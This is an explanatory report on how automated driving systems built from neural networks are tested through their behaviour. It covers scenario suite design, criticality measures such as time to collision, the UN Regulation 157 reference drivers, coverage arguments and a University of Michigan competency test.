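# Behaviour-based testing of automated driving systems: what tests reveal about a learned system and what they cannot prove

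## Why a learned driving system is tested through its behaviour

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. This task includes steering, accelerating, braking, signalling, monitoring the road and choosing what to do next. An ADS works within an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. For example, an ODD might be the streets of a single city in any weather except snow.

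Somebody has to judge whether such a system is safe before it carries passengers. United Nations rules of June 2026 use a competent human driver as the standard and require manufacturers to demonstrate sound design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a summary of a second UN text, lists the same kinds of test and adds a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

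Most of that evidence concerns what the vehicle does. Reviewers of ordinary software can also examine the program itself, but they learn much less from the program of a driving system built from trained neural networks.

### What a reviewer finds in the code

In older driving software, a programmer who wanted the car to give way at roundabouts wrote a rule for roundabouts. A reviewer could find that rule, check it for conflicts with other rules, and work out on paper how the car would react to a given input. Tesla's city-driving software worked this way until version 12, which replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a single network, according to the release notes in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. While demonstrating the new version, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, pointed out that it contained no line of code about roundabouts.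 InsideEVs described how the car nonetheless waited at one for two approaching cars and moved off once the way was clear.

The roundabout behaviour came from training. A neural network is a large arithmetic function, a = f(x; θ), where x is the sensor input, a is the driving action and θ is the set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest form of training, the computer runs through recorded examples of human driving, measures the error L between the network's action and the human driver's, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the total error. A reviewer can read f and L without much trouble, but they describe how the system learns, and its reaction to a child on a scooter depends on θ.

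Reading the parameters θ is not a realistic alternative to testing behaviour. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper by German researchers and engineers from industry, that such models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, too many for any engineer to understand without a simplified representation. The models are also highly nonlinear, so a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a system that handles one case correctly will also handle a similar one. A network may always give the same answer to exactly the same input, but a camera on a real street never delivers exactly the same input twice, and two scenes that look identical to a person can reach the network as quite different numbers.

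### Closed to outsiders, or opaque to everyone

Engineers call a system a black box when they can judge it only by its inputs and outputs. The term covers two different situations, and *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) describes both.

One reason a learned driving system can be a black box is secrecy. Companies keep their source code, model structure and training data to themselves, so an outsider sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Even a readable program would be a black box in this sense if its owner refused to show it. Disclosure solves this problem, and a regulator with the right powers can order it.

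The other kind of opacity is that the makers themselves cannot read the system's weights. Disclosure achieves little here, because a regulator who obtained the weights could not read them either. An essay in Nautilus compares trying to certify an AI system from its source code to trying to certify that people are good by scanning their brains.

Makers acknowledge the second problem. Momchil Tomov, an engineer at the robotaxi developer Motional, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the neural networks in today's self-driving cars are not easy to inspect. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes an earlier attempt to address this in an experimental Motional planner that had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. The planner generates candidate paths,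 scores each for how human-like it is, and chooses the one with the highest score. Engineers could see the scores but not the reasons for them, so the team replaced the final scoring layer with one that first sorts the situation into named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and computes the score from those concepts alone.

Driving performance in simulation changed by less than 1%. The labels were less accurate, with an average precision of 23%, so most of the concepts that the classifier flagged did not match the label in the data. The team concedes that the method can identify the concept behind a stop but cannot explain why the network applied it. When the display showed a nonexistent stopped vehicle as the reason the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, the researchers still needed a behavioural test to confirm that explanation, so they removed the cone and drove past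 again.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

How much a tester can see also depends on how the networks fit together. In a modular design, separate components run in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order: perception finds and classifies objects, prediction forecasts where they will go over the next few seconds, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. People can understand most of what passes between the components, such as a box around each detected vehicle. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether there was a box around the pedestrian. If there wasn't, the fault probably lies in perception.

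The drawback of a modular design is that an early mistake passes down the chain of components. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists this weakness alongside the difficulty of optimising the whole system when each component has its own objective. Hand-written rules also fail to cover rare situations on the street. A modular system is not necessarily transparent either. Motional's planner was one component in such a chain, and its input and output were readable, but the processing between them was not.

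An end-to-end system is an ADS in which one trained network, or a chain trained together, turns sensor data into a driving plan or commands. Training passes the error in the final driving action back through every layer and adjusts each one to improve the driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, argues that such a network can learn subtle value judgements from real driving, as Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reported. But end-to-end training makes the system harder to review, because the signals between layers are whatever numbers happened to work. Research systems such as UniAD keep recognisable stages but train them jointly, a design the 2026 survey calls "modular end-to-end".

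The vehicles now on the road are closer to that middle than the companies' public arguments suggest. Tesla is nearest to the pure form. According to Fortune (2025), it moved city driving to a single network in 2024 and dropped the remaining hand-written driving rules at the end of September that year. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 14 was running in the United States, Canada and South Korea by March 2026. The driver of these private cars must supervise and remains responsible, so the product is not an ADS by the definition above. In June 2025, Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, at first with a safety driver in the passenger seat. The service uses the same family of networks and is meant to drive without supervision.

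Waymo, which has published the largest record of driverless miles of any company in this debate (over 200 million), describes its system differently. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that is trained end to end but also produces structured outputs, such as objects and road layout, that other software can check. A separate onboard layer then checks each path the model proposes. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concluded from the joint training that the two companies' systems differ only in degree.

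In August 2026 Waymo went further and criticised purely end-to-end networks, which go straight from pixels to steering. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in such networks but offers no comparative figures. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of these networks, and observes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo itself, as the firm with the longest record. Claims in favour of end-to-end networks need the same caution. Nebot and Berrio Perez hold that these networks have begun to outperform modular ones, but call Tesla's published collision figures indicative rather than definitive.

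A driving system with a checking layer still needs behavioural tests. Waymo describes its own layer as AI-based, so that layer needs testing too. NVIDIA and Mercedes plan a more classical arrangement, in which a monitor tracks the network's confidence and hands over to rule-based software when that confidence drops. Tests then have to cover whether the monitor hands over when it should. Back-ups can also hide faults. In Motional's trials, rule-based safeguards stopped the car for a cyclist whom the learned planner had not responded to. Testers therefore have to state whether they are testing the entire ADS or only part of it.

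### A proposal borrowed from psychology

People have long studied the human mind without being able to read its program. Utesch, Brandies and colleagues (2020), at the German Aerospace Center's institute for transportation systems, started from this precedent in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars*. They wanted to study the neural networks that drive cars as experimental psychologists had studied memory.

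Researchers developed a model of human memory step by step from people's behaviour, without having to look inside a brain. Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised nonsense syllables and recorded how quickly he forgot them. He lost most of them almost at once, but those he still remembered after a week tended to last. Other experimenters showed people a row of items for a moment and found that they could repeat about five to seven, which suggested a small short-term store alongside a lasting one. Hardly anybody can repeat the row 6 8 4 9 5 1 3 3 7 5 4 5 after a glance, but the same digits are much easier to repeat when grouped as 684,951,337,545, so the short-term store seems to hold meaningful chunks rather than single digits. Utesch and colleagues use this model to predict that a password of five ordinary words (33 characters in their example) should be easier to remember than one of 12 random characters.

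For driving, the prediction matters most because no tester can stage every traffic situation. A list of situations that a car has handled is of limited use unless it supports conclusions about other situations. Utesch and colleagues want to know whether a system reacts to a *kind* of situation, regardless of which objects are in it. They suggest, for instance, showing an automated driving system road signs, lane markings and other road users at different degrees of occlusion, and measuring how it slows, steers or brakes.

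They propose four methods:

- In the experimental psychology method, the tester varies the situation systematically and builds from the reactions a model of the system's abilities and limits.
- Penetration testing, a practice from computer security, means trying to provoke a dangerous reaction as cheaply as possible, for example with mud, tape or a flashlight.
- With the shadowing method (now usually "shadow mode"), the ADS runs in a human-driven car without controlling it, and a recorder stores what it would have done.
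- In supervised driving, the ADS drives in everyday traffic while a human stands ready to take over.

The human driving test is the model for how these methods fit together, because an examiner also cannot look inside a learner's brain. Shadowing corresponds to the theory exam and supervised driving to the practical one. The psychology experiments stand in for what a person learns about traffic on foot or by bicycle before the first lesson. Penetration testing has no counterpart, apparently because examiners assume people can assess and defuse an awkward situation.

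The analogy with testing people is weaker than it looks, as Utesch and colleagues recognise. A learner who passes after some 30 hours of lessons has already spent 16 to 21 years finding out how the world works, and the examiner implicitly relies on that knowledge. A network has only its training data. Software updates can also remove abilities as well as add them, so a finding holds only for the version tested. Ebbinghaus did not have this problem when he studied human memory, because the brain does not receive such updates. Utesch and colleagues hope that standard experiments would make retesting cheap. Human recall turned out to follow a fairly simple model, but a driving network with millions of weights might not, and they do not really address this possibility.

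Secrecy also affects which tests outsiders can run. They can carry out the experiments and the penetration tests without the manufacturer's help, but they need its cooperation for shadowing and supervised driving because it controls the vehicles.

The paper does not test any of this. It states that experimental studies are still needed to find out whether the methods are useful for evaluating an ADS at all, and it leaves the design of an approval procedure to others, so it is best read as a research programme.

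Rahwan and colleagues had called for a much wider one a year earlier. They proposed to study trading algorithms, news rankings, autonomous cars and other systems empirically, much as ethologists study animals, and called this "machine behaviour". They complained that the people who examine these machines are mostly their builders, who seldom have training in experimental method and mainly measure performance on benchmarks. Benchmarks help builders improve the next version but are a poor guide to how a machine will behave in a different environment. To study that, the group wanted randomised experiments, careful observation and population statistics.

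### The terms of a test

Behaviour would need testing even in a driving system without trained networks. Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open road, where developers cannot foresee every situation, and that it would remain even if people had written all the software. In their invented example, an automated vehicle approaches a row of parked cars as a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out. If nobody thought to specify hidden pedestrians, either a rule-based system or a learned one could hit this person.

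In this case, the ODD consists of straight city streets with one lane each way and parking lanes. The *scenario* describes the road, the other road users and how the situation unfolds over time. It becomes a *test case* when the tester fixes every parameter (for example, the car does 40 km/h and the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead) and adds a criterion for passing. Responding to a hidden pedestrian is a *behavioural competency*, a driving ability that the ADS must show in its ODD. *Criticality* measures how close the situation comes to a collision, or how hard a collision is to avoid.

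The *oracle* is the rule or program that decides whether a run passed. Choosing one is hard because the obvious rule, "no collision", can pass a dangerous run. In this case, according to Nolte and colleagues' analysis, the dangerous behaviour is driving past the parked cars too fast to stop in time. A car that did so but missed the pedestrian only because the pedestrian hesitated would satisfy the collision rule, whereas an oracle that also checked speed would fail it.

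Finally, a test can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the tester records and scores the system's output, but the output doesn't affect the scene. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next. Waymo compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. Waymo uses the term slightly more loosely than this report, which counts a simulation as closed-loop if the car's own position responds to its steering, even when the other vehicles follow a recording. The choice affects which faults a test can reveal. Suppose a network steers a few centimetres too far left at every step. Scored against a recording, each output looks nearly right, because the next image always comes from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up and the car ends up in the oncoming lane.

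## How scenario test suites are designed

A scenario suite is a set of test cases meant to cover the situations an ADS will meet in its ODD. Carmakers used to validate driver-assistance features by driving many kilometres on test tracks and public roads. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) judged this too expensive for an ADS and proposed deliberately varying the situations instead. The European Commission has since adopted the idea for approving fully automated vehicles, and its assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use.

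*A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, sets out the steps for testing a camera-based lane keeping system. The system's operational design domain (ODD) is roads without pedestrians, at speeds below 60 km/h. The tester collects situations within this ODD and describes them with parameters such as road curvature. After choosing parameter values and a pass criterion, the tester fixes the software version and the simulator, runs the cases and applies the criterion to every run. Any situation that exposes unexpected behaviour goes into a database for the next round.

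### Where the situations come from

An operational design domain (ODD) mostly rules situations out. A motorway ODD excludes cyclists at junctions, but it doesn't list the ways another driver can cut in, so testers have to get these from other sources.

Scenario design usually starts with experts working out what could go wrong, sometimes by mechanically combining terms from a fixed vocabulary. Menzel and colleagues describe a project in which researchers went through every combination of scene elements and system faults for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on a hard shoulder. This was feasible because the task was so narrow. Menzel and colleagues consider a complete set of requirements impossible for higher levels of automation, and note that experts differ in how much detail they put into a scenario.

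Traffic law also supplies situations and states what the car must do in them, but its wording can be too vague for a program to check. German law, for example, forbids driving so slowly without good reason that one holds up traffic, and a program cannot check "good reason" as it stands. *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* (Schallau and Naujokat, 2022) translates driving situations and rules into formal logic. Its condition for a crossing pedestrian holds if, at some point in the recording, a pedestrian is in the car's lane and less than ten metres ahead. A program can check this condition, although someone had to choose the ten-metre threshold.

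Designers can take scenarios from crash records, which contain combinations of circumstances that have already hurt people. For example, a motorway suite from 2019 includes a reconstruction of a Tesla Model S crash in Switzerland in May 2016. But most crashes on record involve human drivers, and a neural network may fail in situations that people handle without thinking.

Naturalistic driving data, meaning recordings of ordinary traffic, show how people cut in, how often, and which speeds go with which gaps. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) is a collection of concrete scenarios from highD, a set of recordings of German motorway traffic. But dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a large collection contains few of them.

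Carmakers seem to value the recordings most for their realism. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) presented 17 research methods to 21 practitioners at a long-established car company. The practitioners generally preferred methods that learn from real traffic or constrain the scenarios to plausible behaviour. They doubted the value of methods that search only for rule violations, because the resulting scenarios might never happen.

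### From words to ranges to fixed values

Menzel and colleagues defined three levels of scenario description that became standard in the field. The first uses ordinary language so that experts can discuss the scenario, the second gives engineers the ranges within which the system must work, and the third gives the exact numbers a simulator requires. PEGASUS, a German government-funded project on testing automated driving, worked with eight basic motorway situations, including a car pulling in ahead of the ADS (a cut-in), a car ahead leaving the lane (a cut-out) and the tail of a traffic jam.

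The table applies the levels to an invented cut-in.

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Words from an agreed vocabulary | On a straight motorway, a slower car moves into the lane of the ADS, just ahead of it |
| Logical | A range for every parameter | ADS 60–130 km/h; other car 40–100 km/h and always slower; gap 5–60 m; sideways speed 0.3–1.8 m/s |
| Concrete | One value for every parameter | ADS 90 km/h; other car 54 km/h; gap 20 m; sideways speed 1 m/s |

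Most of the work is in turning a functional scenario into a logical one, because a single word can become many parameters. In Menzel and colleagues' example, a car follows a truck through a bend. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car, and "truck" may need dimensions, weight and engine power. A logical scenario can also specify how probable different values are and how they are linked, such as narrower lanes on tighter bends. Without such links, a computer that picks values independently will produce unrealistic roads.

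Only a concrete scenario can run. To turn it into a test case, the tester adds the expected behaviour and the test equipment.

Later writers have found the scheme a little imprecise. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) lists a fourth, "abstract" level that other researchers inserted between functional and logical. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes confusion over whether a concrete scenario specifies the complete path of every vehicle or only some attributes, such as starting speeds. If it specifies only some attributes, the simulator has to fill in the rest, so two simulators could run different tests from the same file.

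### Measuring how critical a situation is

Some of the concrete cut-ins in that logical scenario are harmless and others end in a crash whatever the ADS does. Three common measures of criticality help to tell them apart:

- *Time to collision* (TTC) is the time until impact if both vehicles carry on as they are. For a gap d and a closing speed v, TTC = d/v.
- *Required deceleration* is the constant braking that just avoids contact. Braking at a rate a cancels a closing speed v over a distance of v²/(2a), and setting that distance equal to the gap gives a = v²/(2d).
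- *Post-encroachment time* is for paths that cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other arriving there. If a pedestrian clears the patch at 12.0 seconds and a car reaches it at 13.5 seconds, the value is 1.5 seconds.

In the concrete cut-in above, the ADS is 20 m behind the other car and driving 36 km/h faster, so it closes at 10 m/s. TTC is 20/10 = 2 s and the required deceleration is 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s², which is moderate braking.

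But no driver or computer brakes instantly. During a delay of 0.75 s the ADS closes another 7.5 m, so 12.5 m remain. The required deceleration is now 100/(2 × 12.5) = 4 m/s², and TTC has fallen to 1.25 s.

These measures can also mislead. A car that follows two metres behind another at the same speed has no finite TTC and a required deceleration of zero, although it would almost certainly hit the leader if the leader braked hard. Post-encroachment time can be calculated only after both road users have passed, so it is useful for judging a finished run but can't be used to give a warning during it.

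### Where the oracle draws the line

The simplest oracle for the cut-in is that the cars must not touch. If full braking begins with 12.5 m left, any system that brakes at more than 4 m/s² passes. ASAM gives an example of a stricter criterion, that TTC must never fall below 1.0 s. A system that brakes at just over 4 m/s² would fail this, because its TTC shrinks towards zero over the last few metres. To pass, it needs to brake at 5 m/s² or more. At 5 m/s², TTC reaches its minimum of 1.0 s one second into the braking, when the ADS is 5 m away and still closing at 5 m/s. A system that brakes at more than 4 but less than 5 m/s² therefore passes the first oracle and fails the second.

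Neither rule is based on what anyone could reasonably expect of a driver. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is meant to supply that standard. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, testers can put a simulated competent and careful driver into the same scenario. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the system must avoid it too. An annex describes two such simulated drivers, for cut-ins, cut-outs and sudden braking by the car in front.

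One of the reference drivers only reacts, and it reacts only by braking. In a cut-in it goes through these steps:

1. It notices the other car once that car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander by up to that much.
2. It takes 0.4 s to evaluate the risk, and it regards the situation as dangerous only if TTC is no more than 2 s.
3. Another 0.75 s pass before it starts to brake.
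4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s² on a dry road.

If the gap in the example is 20 m when the reactive driver finishes evaluating the risk, the driver starts to brake 12.5 m from the other car. Because braking takes time to build up, the driver needs about 9.5 m to cancel a closing speed of 10 m/s. It avoids the crash by 3 m, so the ADS must avoid the crash too. If the gap is instead 20 m when the other car crosses the 0.375 m line, it shrinks by another 4 m during the 0.4 s risk evaluation. Braking then starts at 8.5 m and the reactive driver crashes, so the collision counts as unpreventable. The annex allows the driver to brake at 0.85 g once the cars fully overlap, but even that isn't quite enough. Both cases would have the same description in a functional scenario.

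The other reference driver anticipates. It first checks whether the paths of the two cars will meet. If they will, it compares the gap with a safe distance

d_safe = vτ + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2,

where v is its own speed, u is the speed of the other car and τ is a reaction time of 0.75 s. At this distance it could still stop comfortably, at 4 m/s², if the other car braked as hard as 7 m/s², and it would have 2 m left over. An "unsafe" distance replaces the comfortable 4 m/s² with a maximum of 6 m/s² and drops the 2 m. Between the two distances the driver brakes gradually harder, which is why engineers call this the Fuzzy Safety Model.

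At 90 km/h behind a car doing 54 km/h, the anticipating driver starts to brake gently at a gap of about 85 m if it has already detected the cut-in. Its braking reaches 4 m/s² at about 57 m. Both gaps include an extra 2 m because the calculation counts the standstill distance twice, as *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. A separate check for critical situations raises the braking above 4 m/s² if the gap is less than 20 m and the driver has not yet begun to slow down. The example cut-in is exactly on the 20 m boundary.

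The main text of the regulation also has a plain formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if

TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s,

where v is now the closing speed. The first term is the TTC at which braking at 6 m/s² would just be enough, and 0.35 s allows for a delay. For a closing speed of 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The tester measures this later in the manoeuvre than the reactive driver's first step, when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The rule also applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s and the other car keeps its speed.

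According to *The ConScenD Dataset*, the regulation describes its tests only at the functional level, and the technical service, which carries out the approval tests, picks the values. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares how the regulation's reference drivers perform in scenarios from real-world data and in the same scenarios reduced to a few parameters. The simplification influenced the results, and its effect depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criterion. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) reports that starting each scenario a few seconds before the lane change and adding parameters to those in the regulation models real events better.

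A human reference driver is also a modest standard for a machine. According to the United Nations annex, automated systems are expected to be able to prevent some of the crashes that the annex classes as unpreventable. There are also other ways to define a careful driver. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would keep the competent and careful driver as the general standard but let manufacturers explain how they apply it, without presuming that any one approach is better.

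### Choosing values, and how many are enough

A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. Menzel and colleagues mention several methods that software testers already use to choose among them. One is to divide a range into classes within which the system should behave the same way, then test one value from each. Another, boundary value analysis, focuses on the edges of the classes, where experience suggests faults are more common.

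In the cut-in, a useful edge is the gap at which a crash becomes unavoidable. If the reactive driver has just finished evaluating the risk, it needs about 17 m, of which 7.5 m is for the delay and 9.5 m for the braking. Testing an ADS at 15, 17 and 19 m reveals more than testing it at 5 m, where any system would crash, or at 60 m, where none would. The practitioners Song and colleagues consulted agreed that differences in performance are clearest near the safety limit. The edge moves when other values change, so testers often use search algorithms to find it.

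Testers also measure *coverage*, the share of some countable set that the suite has exercised, to decide when they have done enough. The most demanding version counts every combination of parameter values. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10¹⁰ cases. If each simulation takes a minute, 1,000 computers running in parallel need about 19 years to run them all. A software update during that time would make the earlier results doubtful.

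A more modest target is *t-wise coverage*, which requires that, for any t parameters, every combination of their values occurs in at least one case. With ten values per parameter, three-wise coverage needs at least 10³ = 1,000 cases, and usually more. This minimum is the same however many parameters there are, because each case covers many groups of three at once. Such a suite includes every combination of up to three conditions that could trigger a failure, but it can easily miss a failure that needs four, such as a low sun, a wet road, a white lorry and a faded lane marking.

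Researchers who calculated suite sizes in 2019 for an ADS on German motorways chose values of t using data from other kinds of software, because no comparable data existed for automated driving. In those data, no failure had needed more than six conditions together. The researchers assumed that three-wise coverage would be enough at best and that ten-wise coverage would be necessary at worst. For the eight PEGASUS situations and the Swiss crash, testing every combination would have taken around 10³¹ cases, compared with 6.8 million for three-wise coverage and 6.7 × 10¹⁴ for ten-wise coverage.

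The researchers then tried *functional decomposition*, splitting the driving task into layers, much like the components of a modular design, and testing each layer separately. This reduces the number of test cases in three ways. The position of the sun affects camera images but doesn't directly affect planning, so the planning tests can ignore it. A simpler layer should have simpler failures, which allows a smaller t. Similar scenarios can share one set of perception tests. Under these assumptions, the suite shrank from 6.8 million cases to 50,000 for three-wise coverage, and from 6.7 × 10¹⁴ to 3.1 × 10¹³ for ten-wise coverage.

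Even after a saving of 95 to 99%, the suite at the pessimistic end is too large to run. The researchers chose the parameters and step widths themselves and call the choice slightly arbitrary, though they expect the relative saving to be more reliable than the absolute numbers. They also acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that testing the layers separately can replace testing the whole system. An end-to-end system may not have readable signals between its layers to test. For the practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues, one of the more pressing questions was how to adapt methods such as unit testing, in which engineers test each component on its own, to end-to-end systems. They rated it 4.0 out of 5 on average.

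Testers can also measure coverage by counting kinds of situation instead of parameter values. Schallau and Naujokat arrange features such as "junction", "pedestrian crossed" and "must yield" in a tree, and each permitted combination forms a scenario class. Their main measure is the share of these classes that occurred in the recorded runs. They also list pairs of features that never occurred together, which a tester can use to choose what to stage next. But the score depends on which features the tree includes, so a suite can reach 100% without any fallen cargo if nobody thought to include it.

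Industry has no settled way to show that testing is complete either. Of the 12 questions that practitioners put to Song and colleagues, six concerned completeness in general, and one of the two highest-rated was how to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete. The researchers searched for papers on that question, found 159 separate ones and judged only one relevant. Its method picks out real examples of a behavioural competency, such as a lane change, learns which parameter values occur together and generates plausible variations. The practitioners liked the approach, but they still did not know what level of coverage to aim for, how much was achievable, or how a coverage figure relates to safety.

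### The dispute over recorded drives

Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021) argue in *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme* that testing every system with the same standard suite of recorded drives is no better than testing at random. A company could build such a suite by recording many drives in real traffic and selecting the interesting ones, which would narrow down the many possible cases.

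They argue that a good test case targets a potential fault at reasonable cost, since a test that could never reveal a fault wastes money. Whether a test does this depends on the system. As they put it, a good test for a VW Beetle is not automatically a good test for a Ferrari. They imagine a lane-change assistant that, in one recorded situation, pulls in too close behind another car. The recording is a good test because it exposes the fault. The engineers then make the assistant more cautious and replay the recording, and the assistant stays in its lane. The replay therefore no longer tests how much distance the assistant keeps when it changes lanes. The new version might still make the same mistake when the gap is slightly larger, but the old recording doesn't contain that situation.

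Pretschner and colleagues accept that the replay still tests whether the assistant stays in its lane when it should, but see no reason to prefer this recording to the countless others in which it also should. They also reject the comparison with regression tests, which software engineers rerun after every update. Those tests check functions that the update was not supposed to change, whereas here the update changed exactly the behaviour under test.

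One proposal is to keep the type of scenario and generate new values for each system. For a lane change, for example, a search program would vary the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars to make the distance between them and the tested car as small as possible. If that distance falls below the safe minimum, the tester has found a fault. Otherwise, the tester still has a case close to the limit and can explain why it belongs in the suite. However, a heuristic search may miss the worst case, and someone still has to supply the scenario types and a simulator.

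Pretschner and colleagues see a use for recorded drives in checking lists of scenario types. Experts write these lists, and there is no obvious way to tell when one is complete. A program can sort the recorded drives into groups of similar situations, and testers can compare these groups with the list. A group that matches nothing on the list suggests a missing type. Recordings can also reveal whether a parameter matters, for example whether a wet road changes the outcome, and testers can use statistics to estimate how many drives they would need to show that a list is complete.

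The argument is convincing for a suite meant to find faults, but weaker for one meant to compare systems or to estimate how a system would perform in typical traffic. An authority that gives every manufacturer the same recorded situations can at least compare the results. For an estimate, the cases should not depend on the system's weak points, so selecting them at random from real traffic is an advantage. Pretschner and colleagues accept that random tests may complement systematic ones, and object only to random tests replacing them.

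Current practice depends more on tools than on this argument. Engineers at the company that Song and colleagues studied were working towards closed-loop tests, in which traffic reacts to the ADS, but many of their scenarios were still logs of real drives that they could not fully search or modify. A fresh suite for every software version would require varying scenarios on a large scale, which their simulation infrastructure did not yet support.

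## Competency tests modelled on the driving test

A driving examiner checks a short list of skills, such as turning across traffic or joining a roundabout, and infers from them that the candidate can drive, without staging every situation the candidate will meet. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Michigan, propose the Behavioral Competency Test, which applies the same model to automated driving systems. The test treats the system as a black box, so an independent body could run it without the maker's help.

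Liu and colleagues want an independent body because, they say, the details of developers' test protocols remain largely inaccessible, although Waymo has published how it decides whether its system poses an unreasonable risk, and Cruise and Aurora have issued safety reports. They add that Waymo's approach evaluates each subsystem individually, which an outsider cannot do.

The case for testing basic skills rather than rare events is that crashes happen in routine driving. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Abdel-Aty and Ding, in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles occurred with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that a suite made up only of extreme cases would miss many of the situations in which crashes happen, though it does not show that routine situations are especially hard for an ADS, since most driving is routine.

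### From a skill to a set of cases

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's trial of the method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, mostly in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track. The group chose 14 competencies for city driving by day in sunny or cloudy weather. These cover every type of collision between vehicles in the local crash statistics, plus collisions with pedestrians, and these types account for 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. That figure counts crashes by type, whatever the conditions, so it includes rear-end crashes on icy nights even though no test case resembles them.

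The cut-in shows how a competency becomes a set of test cases. The tester cannot set the speed of a black-box ADS, so the tester controls only the other car, choosing its distance ahead of the ADS and its speed relative to the ADS when it starts to change lanes. The car then follows a fixed curve at constant speed, whatever the ADS does, so the initial distance and relative speed define the case completely. To find realistic values, the group extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a collection of recorded traffic.

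Cases drawn at random from those recordings would mostly be easy. The group therefore calculated the minimum braking that each possible cut-in requires, and graded this minimum by how hard human drivers had braked in the recordings.

| Risk level | Braking needed to avoid a collision | Human drivers who braked harder |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 m/s² | 80% or more |
| Low | 0.27–1.96 m/s² | 10–80% |
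| Medium | 1.96–4.41 m/s² | 1–10% |
| High | 4.41–7.06 m/s² | Under 1% |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 m/s² | Beyond the grip of tyres on a dry road |

On this scale, the earlier cut-in example, which needed braking of 2.5 m/s², is medium risk. The test leaves out trivial and infeasible cases and samples the other three levels, most densely at high risk. Braking does not help much when an oncoming car drifts into the lane, so the group grades that case by the time left to change lanes. At junctions, the ADS can avoid a collision by braking or accelerating, and the grade accounts for both.

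Each case runs three times because both the ADS and the simulator vary between runs. A collision in any run fails the case, one failed case fails the competency, and one failed competency fails the test. The test is stricter than the United Nations rule for motorway systems, whose reactive reference driver takes more than a second to start braking. The Michigan grading seems to allow no reaction time, so a cut-in that requires braking at 7 m/s² from the first instant counts as high-risk but passable.

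### How a pass is meant to cover untested cases

For each competency, the group tests between 33 and 99 cases. To get from those cases to the competency as a whole, Liu and colleagues assume that a passed case vouches for its neighbours. If the ADS passes a case *c*₀, it will with high probability also pass any case within a radius of

γ(*c*₀) = 1/δ(*c*₀),

where δ is the risk of the case. An easy pass covers a wide neighbourhood and a hard pass a small one, which is why the hard region needs more test points. If δ is four times as high, the radius is a quarter as long and, with two parameters, the neighbourhood has a sixteenth of the area.

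The confidence after *n* passed cases is then

Conf(*n*) = 1 − ∫ *p*(*c*) *q*(*c*) d*c*,

taken over the region that the *n* neighbourhoods cover. Here *p*(*c*) is the remaining probability of a crash at case *c*. It rises with the risk of the case and falls with every passed case nearby. The weight *q*(*c*) is proportional to 1/δ(*c*), so easy cases count for more. The tester adds cases until the confidence exceeds a target, which was 95% for Autoware.

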